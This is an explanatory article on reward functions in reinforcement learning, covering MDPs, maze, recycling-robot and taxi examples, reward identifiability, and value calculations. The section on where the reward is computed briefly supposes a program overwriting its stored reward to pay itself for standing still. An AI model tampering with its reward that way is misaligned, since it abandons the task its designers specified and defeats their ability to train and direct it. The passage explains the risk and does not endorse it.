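# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: how R(s, a, s') scores an agent

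## Agents, environments and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, after each action. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. A learning method adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total reward it collects over time, without being given a list of correct actions. Engineers have used this approach to train game-playing programs for backgammon and chess, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. Because training pushes the program toward whatever earns the most reward, the reward function in effect defines the task, and an error in it changes what the program is trained to do.

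### The loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, distinguishes between an agent and its environment. The agent learns and chooses actions, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. The word "agent" does not imply a mind. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, use "decision maker" for the same thing, and remark that computer scientists and engineers prefer "agent" or "controller" because the chooser may be inanimate.

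Time runs in steps, numbered from 0. At each step the agent observes the state, which is the situation it is in, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state, from which it chooses again. Writing S for states, A for actions and R for rewards, the record of what happens begins like this:

S0, A0, R1, S1, A1, R2, S2, A2, R3, …

The reward for action A0 is numbered 1 because it arrives with the next state, S1, though numbering it 0 is also common. A step is the interval between one decision and the next, and its length can vary.

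A very small maze will serve as an example. It has four cells and an exit. From the start cell the way leads east to a junction. North of the junction is a dead end; east of it is a passage, and east of the passage is the exit. At each step a robot tries to move one cell north, south, east or west, and if it drives into a wall it stays where it is. Every step it takes before it is out earns a reward of −1, a common choice for mazes, according to Sutton and Barto, since it favours a quick escape. The quickest run reads:

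start, east, −1, junction, east, −1, passage, east, −1, exit

Its rewards add up to −3. A robot that turns north at the junction has to come back, so it takes five steps and ends with a total of −5.

Each step of such a run is a transition, written (s, a, s'), where s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, and s' is the state that followed. The first transition here is (start, east, junction), and the reward function assigns it −1.

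### The Markov decision process

The mathematical object that describes a task of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has six parts.

| Part | What it fixes | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can occur | Start, junction, dead end, passage, exit |
| Actions | What the agent can do in each state | North, south, east, west |
| Transition probabilities, P | How likely each successor state is, given the state and the action | East from the start leads to the junction for certain |
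| Starting distribution | How likely each state is at step 0 | Always the start cell |
| Reward function, R | One number for each transition | −1 for every step until the robot is out |
| Discount factor, γ | How much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future | 1, meaning no reduction |

Authors differ slightly on which components to list. Puterman and Chan count five, including the length of the planning period but not the starting distribution. These differences don't matter as long as everything needed to calculate a score is specified somewhere.

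P(s'|s, a) is the probability that the successor state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. On a dry floor, every such probability in the maze is 0 or 1. If the wheels slip one time in ten and leave the robot where it was, then P(junction|start, east) is 0.9 and P(start|start, east) is 0.1. For any state and action, the probabilities of all possible successors add up to 1. These probabilities cover only the net change between one decision and the next, so even if a wheel slips, catches and slips again within a single step, the successor state is just the cell where the robot ends up.

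Blackwell gives a simple interpretation of the discount factor β in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*. The decision maker acts once a day, and a unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ. If β is 0.9, a unit ten days ahead is worth about 0.35.

An MDP describes the task but does not specify how much of that description the agent knows. In most reinforcement learning, the agent starts without the transition probabilities and must learn by trial what its actions lead to. If it knows all six parts in advance, it can in principle calculate how to act well, although for large problems the calculation can take far too long to carry out.

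The formalism came from the study of industrial and commercial decisions. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to choose a series of decisions when each one changes the system the next one acts on. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) treated the problem in general, and *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) took a factory machine that wears out as its motivating case. Ronald Howard, who published a book on the subject in 1960, had come to it through the problem of mailing Sears, Roebuck catalogues. Howard (2002) recalls that the reward for each season's transition was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton later used this mathematics to frame reinforcement learning as a general problem. The ACM, the computing society that gave them its Turing Award, dates this work from the early 1980s.

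### Policies, trajectories and episodes

An MDP leaves the choice of actions open, so it does not determine by itself what will happen. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. "Go east in every cell" is a policy for the maze. Another is to toss a coin between north and east at the junction and go east everywhere else, except in the dead end, which needs its own rule for getting out.

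A trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as the one written out above. Given an MDP and a policy, the probability of a trajectory is the chance of the starting state, times the chance that the policy picks the first action, times the chance of the successor state, and so on. With slipping wheels and the coin-tossing policy, the three-step escape has probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.36. The other runs, in which the robot slips at least once, visits the dead end, or both, have a total probability of about 0.64.

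Letting a policy use the past does not increase the expected reward it can earn. A robot with a memory could follow the rule "north on the first visit to the junction, east on the second", and Puterman and Chan allow policies that depend on the whole history. But Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, reports a result by Derman and Strauch that for any such policy, there is another that uses only the current state and the step number, and produces each combination of state and action, at each step, with the same probability. The expected total reward depends only on those probabilities, so the two policies earn the same on average. When rewards are discounted and the process has no fixed end, some policy that always picks the same action in a given state does as well as any policy can.

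Using a policy also saves a great deal of work. There are 4^10 possible ten-move plans, more than a million, and a plan fails the first time the wheels slip. A simple policy needs only four entries, one for each cell. Bellman argued for policies for this reason, since someone who knows what to do in the present state doesn't need to make later decisions in advance.

Many tasks break up naturally into separate attempts, called episodes, each of which ends in a terminal state. In the maze, the exit is the terminal state. When the robot reaches it, the episode ends and the next one begins in a state drawn from the starting distribution, whatever happened before. Episodes can differ in length. A maze with two exits, one better than the other, would still need only one terminal state, because the reward for the last transition can reflect the difference. Other tasks, such as running a chemical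 plant, have no natural end. To cover both kinds of task with the same formulas, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a state that leads only back to itself and always yields a reward of zero, which leaves the total unchanged.

### The Markov property

The "Markov" in the name means that the probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend only on the present state and the action, not on anything earlier. The maze meets this condition. Going east from the junction, for example, leads to the passage whether the robot has just arrived from the start or has been in and out of the dead end six times.

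If the exit has a door that opens only after the robot has touched a switch in the dead end, the robot's cell is no longer enough to serve as the state. Moving east from the passage leads out of the maze if the robot has already touched the switch, and into a closed door if it hasn't. The Markov property holds again if the state also records whether the switch has been touched. The start, junction and passage each become two states, one with the door shut and one with it open. The dead end remains one state because the robot always touches the switch there, so the four non-terminal states become seven. Sutton and Barto advise reading the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, which means the state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

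The same goes for rewards. If a designer wants to give a bonus for the first visit to the dead end and nothing for later ones, a reward function based only on the cell, the action and the next cell can't express this, because the bonus depends on history. Adding a record of earlier visits to the state would make this possible.

Real machines often fail to meet the condition because their sensors are limited. A robot that can detect only how many openings its cell has will receive the same signal at the start and in the dead end, since each has one opening. Yet moving east takes it to the junction from the start and into a wall from the dead end. The robot is receiving an observation of the state rather than the state itself, so memory becomes useful.

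### Where the reward is computed

In the loop, the reward comes from the environment. This can look odd when all the hardware is in one place. Suppose the maze robot carries its motors, an exit sensor, a small circuit that issues −1 after each move, and the learning program. It would be natural to call the whole machine the agent.

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment much further in. They assign anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment. The learning program can send the command "east", but it cannot make the wheels grip, the sensor report an exit or the circuit issue a number other than −1. The wheels, sensor and circuit are therefore part of the environment, and the agent is only the part that selects the command. By the same rule, a person's muscles and sense organs would also be part of the environment.

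The boundary between agent and environment doesn't depend on what the agent knows. A program in a maze might have a complete map and the exact formula for the reward, but the formula would still be part of the environment, and in a maze of a million cells the program would still have a hard problem to solve. The reward is kept outside the agent because it defines the task. If the program could set its own reward, it could give itself a large one for standing still, and it would no longer be trained to get out of the maze.

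The boundary between agent and environment can also depend on the question under study. One program might choose a direction and a second might control the wheels to follow it. For the second program, the chosen direction is part of the state, and it could be rewarded for driving straight.

Placing the reward outside the agent is a modeling convention and doesn't physically protect the reward. On an actual robot, the reward is stored in a few bytes of memory. A program that could overwrite those bytes would have an action that the MDP omits, so conclusions drawn from the MDP would not apply to that program.

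### Scores and instructions

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer. At the junction, the program would be told that the answer was "east", whichever way it had been inclined to go. A reward, by contrast, scores the step the agent took without showing what the other steps would have earned.

In the maze, the agent cannot tell from a single reward whether it chose well. It receives −1 whether it goes east from the junction or north into the dead end. Only the totals differ, −3 for going east and −5 for going north, and the agent cannot tell from the −5 alone that the second step was the mistake. It therefore has to compare different actions in the same state by trying them, which sometimes means taking one that looks worse. It also has to work out how each choice contributed to the total, and most learning methods do this by estimating how much reward is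 still to come from each state.

The designer does not have to know the solution. A robot in a maze can be given a reward of −1 per step by someone who has never seen the maze's layout, and it may find a route that nobody had thought of. Whether every goal can be expressed as such a number is a separate question; the claim that it can is called the reward hypothesis. Sutton and Barto advise using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, and leaving open how. Under this advice, a designer who knows that north is a dead end would not add a penalty for going there, but would build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is, where later experience can correct it if it is wrong.

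## The function R(s, a, s'): its inputs and its output

The maze has about the simplest reward function possible, with −1 for every step until the robot is out. In most tasks the reward differs from one transition to another, and the reward function is the complete list of these rewards. In symbols,

R : S × A × S → ℝ

In the notation R: S × A × S → ℝ, S is the set of all states, A is the set of all actions, and S × A × S is the set of all triples (s, a, s') formed from them. ℝ is the set of real numbers. The arrow means that R assigns exactly one real number to each triple. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition.

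The maze has five states and four actions, so its reward function covers 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 triples. Most of them describe steps that cannot happen, such as (start, east, exit). On a dry floor, each state-action pair leads to one next state, so only 20 transitions are possible. If the wheels sometimes slip, 27 are possible, because each of the seven moves that lead into another cell can also leave the robot where it was.

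The agent controls only one of the three inputs, the action a. The reward also depends on the next state s', so R scores a step that has already happened.

### One number, without a unit

States and actions can be lists of numbers. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces a chemical. Its state consists of many sensor readings, and each action sets both a temperature and a stirring rate. The reward is still a single number, such as how fast the vat is producing the chemical at that moment.

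R returns a single number, so a designer who cares about several things has to combine them. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot arm that moves objects earns +1 for each object it places and a small negative reward for jerky motion. Before training begins, the designer has to choose the size of the negative reward, which determines how much jerkiness cancels out the +1 for placing an object.

The reward can be positive, negative or zero, and it has no unit. It may equal an amount of money or a count of objects, but what matters mathematically is how rewards compare with one another. If a robot earns 1 for each can it collects and −3 whenever someone has to rescue it, one rescue cancels out three cans. If both numbers were doubled, one rescue would still cancel out three cans.

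### Random rewards

The same transition does not always bring the same reward. A robot that searches an office and ends with a low battery may have found one can or three. A function with one number per triple cannot record this variation, so Sutton and Barto begin with a more detailed object, p(s', r|s, a). This is the probability that the successor is s' and the reward is r, given the state and the action. They then define the reward function as an average:

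r(s, a, s') = E[R_t | S_{t−1} = s, A_{t−1} = a, S_t = s'] = Σ_r r · p(s', r|s, a) / p(s'|s, a)

E stands for the expected value, or mean. The conditions after the bar restrict it to cases in which the agent took action a in state s and ended up in s'. The sum runs over all possible rewards.

Suppose a search ends with a low battery and one can with probability 0.2, a low battery and two cans with probability 0.4, and a low battery and three cans with probability 0.2. The total probability of ending with a low battery is then 0.8. Multiplying each number of cans by its probability and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.6. Dividing by 0.8 gives the average for searches that end with a low battery, which is 2 cans.

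If a transition always brings the same reward, the mean equals that reward, so the two definitions agree. If the reward varies, R(s, a, s') is the mean. An agent that aims for the highest expected return does no worse by using the mean, because the expected return depends on the individual rewards only through their means.

The two definitions also differ on transitions that cannot occur. Sutton and Barto's formula would divide zero by zero, so they put a dash in place of a reward. Under the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, R still has a value for these transitions, but R(start, east, exit) could be −1 or a million and the maze robot would never receive it. The value would matter only if someone changed the maze so that the start cell led straight to the exit.

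### Numbering the rewards

There are two conventions for numbering the reward that follows action A_t:

R_{t+1} = R(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})

R_t = R(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})

The sequence S0, A0, R1, S1, … follows the first convention. Sutton and Barto's formula for r(s, a, s') does too, but its time indices are shifted back by one, so R_t appears with S_{t−1} and A_{t−1}.

The choice of convention doesn't affect what the agent earns, but mixing the two can corrupt recorded data. If one program writes the log under the first convention and another reads it under the second, each reward is matched to the action after the one that earned it. A robot that ran out of power while searching would then appear to have lost 3 points for its first action after being rescued.

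### The recycling robot

Sutton and Barto work out a complete reward table for a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The learning program chooses whether to search for cans for a while, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base and recharge, but it does not steer the wheels or the gripper. It bases its choice on whether the battery charge is high or low. Recharging is available only when the charge is low, since it would be pointless when the charge is high.

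A search that starts with a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts with a low charge leaves it low with probability β and empties the battery with probability 1 − β. If the battery empties, the robot shuts down, and someone has to rescue it and recharge it to high, all within the same step.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 each time it has to be rescued. The expected number of cans is r_search for a period of searching and r_wait for a period of waiting, where r_search > r_wait. The robot collects no cans while it recharges or on a step when its battery runs out.

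| State s | Action a | Successor s' | P(s'\|s, a) | r(s, a, s') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | r_search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | r_search |
| low | search | high | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | search | low | β | r_search |
| high | wait | high | 1 | r_wait |
| high | wait | low | 0 | – |
| low | wait | high | 0 | – |
| low | wait | low | 1 | r_wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |
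| low | recharge | low | 0 | – |

All three inputs affect the reward. The next state matters because when the robot searches with a low battery, it receives r_search if the battery stays low and −3 if it ends up high. The action matters because going from low to high gives a reward of −3 by searching and 0 by recharging. The starting state matters because a search that ends with a high battery gives r_search if the battery began high and −3 if it began low.

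The worst reward, −3, comes with a full battery, even though that is the better state to be in, because it penalizes the rescue that recharged the robot. The table has no separate state for being stranded, so the triple can only show a rescue as a change from low to high during a search. This sign is reliable because nothing else in this model can recharge a searching robot. If the robot had a solar panel, the triple (low, search, high) would cover both rescues and solar recharging, and its reward would be an average of the two. To score them separately, the designer would have to add a state such as "just rescued".

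### Averaging over successors

The robot has to choose its action before it knows the successor. To compare actions, it helps to have one number for each state and action, which is the average of the rewards weighted by the probabilities of the successors:

r(s, a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) R(s, a, s')

Suppose β is 0.8 and r_search is 2. Searching with a low battery then has an average reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. For every other combination of state and action in the table, the reward is the same for every possible next state.

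Many texts treat r(s, a) as the reward function itself. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, defines it this way from the start, as the mean over random rewards and random successor states. r(s, a) and R(s, a, s') give the same expected returns. Over a thousand searches with a low battery, the robot's expected total reward is 1,000 whether each search earns its own 2 or −3, or a flat 1.0.

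Averaging R(s, a, s') over successor states hides how much the rewards vary. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, illustrate the effect with a small inventory problem. A warehouse with room for two units starts empty and operates for two periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each sale brings in 8, and each unit left at the end is worth 1. Demand in each period is zero, one or two units, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The reward depends on the successor state, which is the remaining stock, because the number of units sold is the stock after ordering minus the stock that remains.

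Ordering two units for an empty warehouse costs 8, so the reward for that period is −8, 0 or 8, depending on demand, with an average of 0. Replacing the three rewards with this average does not change which policy has the highest expected total, or what that total is. But it matters to a manager who wants the best possible chance of a total above 7.5. With the original rewards, the best policy achieves this with probability 0.6875, while a calculation with the averaged rewards gives only 0.25. Anyone who cares about the risk of a bad outcome, and not just the average, therefore needs R(s, a, s').

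Averaging also mixes the transition probabilities into the reward. The 1.0 for searching with a low battery is correct only while β is 0.8. If the battery wears out and β falls to 0.5, the average becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so someone has to recalculate the short form's reward function as well as update P. In the long form, only P changes, and the rewards stay at 2 and −3 because cans are as valuable as before and rescues as undesirable.

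### Shorter forms and how to convert between them

An even shorter form, R(s), depends only on the state the agent is in. The forms differ in how many numbers they require, which for n states and m actions comes to the following:

| Form | Numbers required | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| R(s) | n | 5 |
| R(s, a) | n × m | 20 |
| R(s, a, s') | n × m × n | 100 |

Any reward function written as R(s) or R(s, a) can also be written as R(s, a, s') without changing the rewards. R(s, a) is the special case where the reward is the same for every successor state s', and R(s) is the case where it is also the same for every action.

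In some tasks, the next state s' adds no information. Santana describes a grid of 25 cells in which an agent gets −1 for trying to move off the edge and 0 otherwise. Each action has one certain result, so the current cell and the action determine both the next cell and the reward. R(s, a, s') can hold more information than R(s, a) only when the next state depends partly on chance.

Converting R(s, a, s') to a shorter form without averaging over s' requires extra states. One exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is to convert R(s, a, s') to R(s, a) while keeping the same optimal policies, and then to do the same from R(s, a) to R(s). Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, solves the first part by splitting every step into two half-steps.

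In the first half-step, the agent takes action a in state s and moves to an auxiliary state that stands for the whole transition (s, a, s'). It gets there with probability P(s'|s, a) and receives no reward. In the second half-step, its only available action always leads to s' and gives the reward for the transition. For example, when the recycling robot searches with a low battery, it first enters either "search about to end low", which has a reward of 2, or "search about to end in a rescue", which has a reward of −3.

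Each original step now takes two, so Busa replaces the discount factor γ with its square root and divides each reward by that square root. If γ is 0.81, the new discount factor is 0.9, and the reward of 2 becomes 2/0.9, or about 2.22. It arrives one half-step late, so it is discounted to 0.9 × (2/0.9) = 2, its original value. The next ordinary state is two half-steps away, so everything from there on is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as before.

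Every sequence of events then has the same return as in the original process, so this method preserves the risks as well as the averages. It also solves the second half of the exercise, because the reward now depends on the state alone. Each auxiliary state offers only one action, and every original state has a reward of zero. The method adds one state for each possible transition, so the recycling robot, which has seven transitions, goes from two states to nine.

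Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a different construction that does not split the steps. Each new state records the latest transition and its reward. The agent receives this reward one step late, when the record is the current state, and receives zero reward on the first step. Dividing the rewards by γ offsets the extra discounting caused by the delay. Ma and Yu prove that every policy for the original process has a counterpart in the new one with the same distribution of returns, even if the original rewards are random.

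Because such conversions exist, Skalse and colleagues consider the choice of form usually a formality for someone describing a task. They make an exception for reward functions learned from data. The auxiliary states are mathematical constructs, so a recording of someone's behaviour may contain no information about them. Anyone who learns a reward of the form R(s, a) from such a recording is in effect assuming that the true reward does not depend on the successor state.

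### Different rewards with the same average

Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. One reward function assigns 10 to the first and 0 to the second, and another, otherwise identical, assigns 5 to each. The average is 5 in both cases, so every policy has the same expected return under either function, and an agent trained on either has the same incentive to take the action.

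Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution for any change to R that keeps the average Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) R(s, a, s') the same for every state and action. For example, the reward for one successor state can rise if the reward for another falls by enough to compensate. The reward for an impossible transition can change freely because it has a weight of zero in the average.

Under a given policy, two reward functions give the same expected return for every starting state and first action exactly when they differ by S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their expected value for each state and action. This limits methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. If the behaviour depends on the rewards only through expected returns, even unlimited observations cannot distinguish rewards of 10 and 0 for two equally likely next states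 from rewards of 5 for both. A separate section covers other changes to R that can leave the best behaviour the same.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the two probabilities stay equal. If they change to 0.9 and 0.1, the first reward function averages 9 and the second still averages 5. Suppose another action always gives a reward of 7 and the two actions are otherwise identical. At equal probabilities, the certain 7 is better under both reward functions. At the new probabilities, an agent trained on the first function should choose the uncertain action, while an agent trained on the second should still choose the certain 7.

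Restricting the learned reward to the form R(s, a) removes the ambiguity, because reward can no longer be shifted between successor states. But when the transition probabilities change, the learned reward stays correct only if the true reward does not depend on the successor state. The recycling robot's reward does depend on it, so a learner restricted to R(s, a) would assign 1.0 to searching with a low battery, and would keep that figure after the battery had worn out and the correct average had fallen to −0.5.

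### Reusing a learned reward when the environment changes

Engineers often learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another. They may, for instance, train in a simulation that does not quite match the real machine. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows how badly this can go in the worst case. Let P₁ be the transition probabilities where the learning takes place and P₂ those where the reward function will be used. Let R₁ be the true reward function, and let L(s, a) be any function at all that assigns a number to each state and action. Then there is a reward function R₂ that satisfies two conditions:

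Σ_{s'} P₁(s'|s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = Σ_{s'} P₁(s'|s, a) R₁(s, a, s') for every s and a

Σ_{s'} P₂(s'|s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = L(s, a) for every s and a where P₁ and P₂ differ

The first condition means that R₂ is an S'-redistribution of the true reward, so observations that depend only on expected returns in the first environment cannot rule it out. The second means that R₂'s averages in the new environment can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

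In the proof, the two conditions become a pair of linear equations for each state and action. The unknowns are the rewards R₂(s, a, s'), one for each successor s'. Two linear equations can contradict each other only if the coefficients of one are a multiple of the coefficients of the other. Here the coefficients are probabilities that add up to 1 in each equation, so one set can be a multiple of the other only if the two are identical. The equations therefore have a solution wherever P₁ and P₂ differ.

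In the example with two successors, suppose the true rewards are 10 and 0, and the odds change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. To make the new average −100, the rewards x and y have to satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 5

0.9x + 0.1y = −100

The solution is x = −126.25 and y = 136.25. A learner that learned these values would match every expected return in the first environment, but in the second it would rate an action with a true average of 9 as extremely bad.

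The smaller the change in the probabilities, the more extreme the rewards must be to produce the same average. If the first probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, an average of −100 requires rewards of −5,245 and 5,255. The theorem sets no limit on the size of rewards, and a limit would greatly reduce how far the learned average could move. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, the same change in probability could move the average from 5 only as far as 4.9 or 5.1.

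Small errors can still reverse a ranking when the alternatives are nearly equal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how learned reward functions rank policies, rather than how large their averages are. It proves that if the new environment's transition probabilities differ at all from the original's, even in a single state, the data cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies there as the true one. Two reward functions can both fit the data and still be as far apart as possible on the paper's measure of how differently they rank policies.

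They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can go up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery during learning, so each action moves the agent straight ahead or along either neighbouring diagonal, with equal probability. Two reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 for going up or down. On a floor that isn't slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

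This effect doesn't require extreme numbers. One reward function could return 1 for any movement with a rightward component, −1 for any with a leftward component, and 0 for straight up or down. The other could return −1 for straight right, 2 for each diagonal to the right, the same values with opposite signs for the moves to the left, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, going right averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second function, the same as under the first. Once the floor is dry, only the straight moves occur, so the second function returns −1 for going right and 1 for going left.

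These results concern what the data can guarantee, and they do not show that a learning method would select the misleading function. A method biased toward simple reward functions might well select the first of the two on the grid, and it would be right if the true reward is also simple. But it would be right because of the simplicity assumption, since the observations fit both functions equally well.

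Combining observations from several environments, as Skalse and colleagues suggest, can narrow the choice. In the example with two successors, the rewards must be 10 and 0 if their average is 5 when the successors are equally likely and 9 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can reveal still more, since a piece can be as short as one transition. If a person's choices follow a known pattern of random error, an unlimited number of such comparisons determines R(s, a, s') for every transition that can occur, and the theorem no longer applies. The rewards for impossible transitions remain unknown, however, and a new environment may make some of them possible.

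## From single rewards to scores for behaviour and for actions

An action affects which rewards the agent can earn later, so the action with the highest average reward on the next step is often not the best one. Reinforcement learning therefore combines the rewards R(s, a, s') from successive steps into other scores. The return scores one course of events, a value scores a state or an action, and the policy score J ranks whole policies.

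A small problem about a taxi driver lets us calculate all of these quantities. Howard (1960) introduced the problem in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, and Bricker (2001) solves it in *MDP* under several definitions of good performance.

### The taxi problem

The driver works in three towns, A, B and C. After each trip, the driver chooses whether to look for the next passenger by cruising the streets, waiting at the nearest taxi stand, or waiting for a radio call from the dispatcher. Radio calls do not reach town B. The passenger's destination may be in the same town or another one, and the next search begins there. The state is the driver's current town, the action is the way of finding a passenger, and the successor state is the destination town. The reward is the profit on the trip in dollars, which depends on all three.

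| Town | Action | Chance of a trip to A, B, C | Profit on a trip to A, B, C | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cruise | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 10, 4, 8 | 8 |
| A | Stand | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 | 8, 2, 4 | 2.75 |
| A | Radio | 1/4, 1/8, 5/8 | 4, 6, 4 | 4.25 |
| B | Cruise | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 14, 0, 18 | 16 |
| B | Stand | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 | 8, 16, 8 | 15 |
| C | Cruise | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 10, 2, 8 | 7 |
| C | Stand | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
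| C | Radio | 3/4, 1/16, 3/16 | 4, 0, 8 | 4.5 |

The last column is the average reward r(s, a).

Cruising has the highest average in every town, so a driver who looked only one trip ahead would always cruise. What this earns in the long run depends on how often each town comes up. Let a, b and c be the shares of trips that start in A, B and C. Each trip starts where the last one ended, so the shares must satisfy

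a = a/2 + b/2 + c/4

b = a/4 + c/4

a + b + c = 1

The second and third equations give b = (1 − b)/4, so b is 0.2. The first then gives a = 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for c. The long-run average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.4 × 7 = 9.2 dollars a trip.

A driver who always waits at the stand has different shares, about 0.067 for A, 0.857 for B and 0.076 for C. The average is 0.067 × 2.75 + 0.857 × 15 + 0.076 × 4, or 13.34 dollars a trip. That is 45% more than cruising earns, even though the stand has a lower average in every town.

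The difference comes from town B, which is by far the most profitable. Cruising there earns $16 on average but always takes the driver to A or C. Waiting at the stand in B earns only one dollar less and keeps the driver in B seven times out of eight. Waiting at the stand in A or C takes the driver to B three times out of four.

### The return

The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, with each reward discounted according to how far in the future it lies:

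G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Bricker uses a discount factor of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Suppose a driver starts in A, always waits at the stand, and gets a passenger to B followed by two passengers within B. The profits are 2, 16 and 16 dollars, so these three trips contribute 2 + 16/1.2 + 16/1.44 = 26.44 to the return. Another driver starts in A but cruises, and gets two passengers within A and one to C. The profits are 10, 10 and 8 dollars, which contribute 23.89. The first driver earns eight dollars less on the first trip but has a higher discounted total after three.

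A return is often easier to calculate backwards, because the return from any step is the reward on that step plus γ times the return from the next one. For the first driver, the return from the third trip is 16, the return from the second is 16 + 16/1.2 = 29.33, and the return from the first is 2 + 29.33/1.2 = 26.44.

In the maze, γ could be 1 because every run that reaches the exit has a finite total. The taxi problem has no last trip, so undiscounted totals would grow without limit under any sensible policy and could not rank the policies. With a discount factor below 1, a steady reward of c per step has a return of c/(1 − γ), which is 6c for the taxi. The average profit per trip also gives a finite score.

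The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best, even when the profits and probabilities stay the same. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and cruising is best for the taxi everywhere. As γ rises, waiting at the stand becomes the better choice in B at about 0.14, in C at about 0.52, and in A at about 0.79. A factor of 1/1.2, or about 0.83, is only just above the threshold for A, so the stand should beat cruising there by very little.

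### Values and the Bellman equation

A return depends partly on luck, since the same driver with the same policy may get different passengers. A value is an expected return, the average over everything that could happen under a given policy π. The state value V_π(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from starting in s, taking action a once, and following π from then on. Action a doesn't have to be the one π would choose, so action values can score alternatives to the policy's choice.

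Averaging over individual courses of events would be laborious because there are infinitely many. The backward rule for returns gives a shortcut, named after Richard Bellman:

Q_π(s, a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV_π(s')]

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q_π(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The square brackets contain the reward for one transition plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The first equation averages this sum over the possible next states, and the second averages over the actions the policy might choose. If the policy always picks the same action in s, V_π(s) is the action value of that action.

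For a driver who always waits at the stand, the equations amount to three linear equations in three unknowns, one for each town. With γ = 1/1.2, their only solution is V(A) = 68.37, V(B) = 81.91 and V(C) = 69.56. The Bellman equation for waiting at the stand in A confirms the first of these:

| Destination | Probability | Profit R(s, a, s') | Discounted value of the destination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
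| A | 1/16 | 8 | 56.98 | 64.98 |
| B | 3/4 | 2 | 68.26 | 70.26 |
| C | 3/16 | 4 | 57.97 | 61.97 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 68.37. A trip to B pays the least of the three but has the highest sum, because it leaves the driver in the best town.

The same state values give the action values for the other two choices in A. The driver takes the alternative for one trip and then goes back to waiting at stands:

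- Stand: 2.75 + (68.37/16 + 81.91 × 3/4 + 69.56 × 3/16)/1.2 = 2.75 + 65.62 = 68.37
- Cruise: 8 + (68.37/2 + 81.91/4 + 69.56/4)/1.2 = 8 + 60.05 = 68.05
- Radio: 4.25 + (68.37/4 + 81.91/8 + 69.56 × 5/8)/1.2 = 4.25 + 59.01 = 63.26

Cruising earns 5.25 more on the first trip but 5.58 less on all later trips combined. The radio call earns less than cruising on the first trip and leaves the driver in a worse position, because it rarely leads to B.

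The discounted values are also consistent with the long-run average. Weighting the three state values by the share of trips that start in each town gives 80.07, which is six times the average profit of 13.34. Starting in town A has a lower value because the first few trips are likely to be less profitable than usual.

### Advantages and how to improve a policy

The advantage of an action is Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s). It measures how much the expected return changes if the agent takes that action once instead of following the policy, then returns to the policy. For the driver who always waits at the stand, the advantages in A are 0 for the stand, −0.33 for cruising and −5.12 for the radio. In B, cruising has an advantage of −8.44, despite its higher average profit. In C, the advantages are −2.27 for cruising and −7.19 for the radio.

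None of these is positive, so no single departure from the policy helps. In a discounted MDP, this proves that the policy is optimal, because any other policy only adds more departures, none of which helps.

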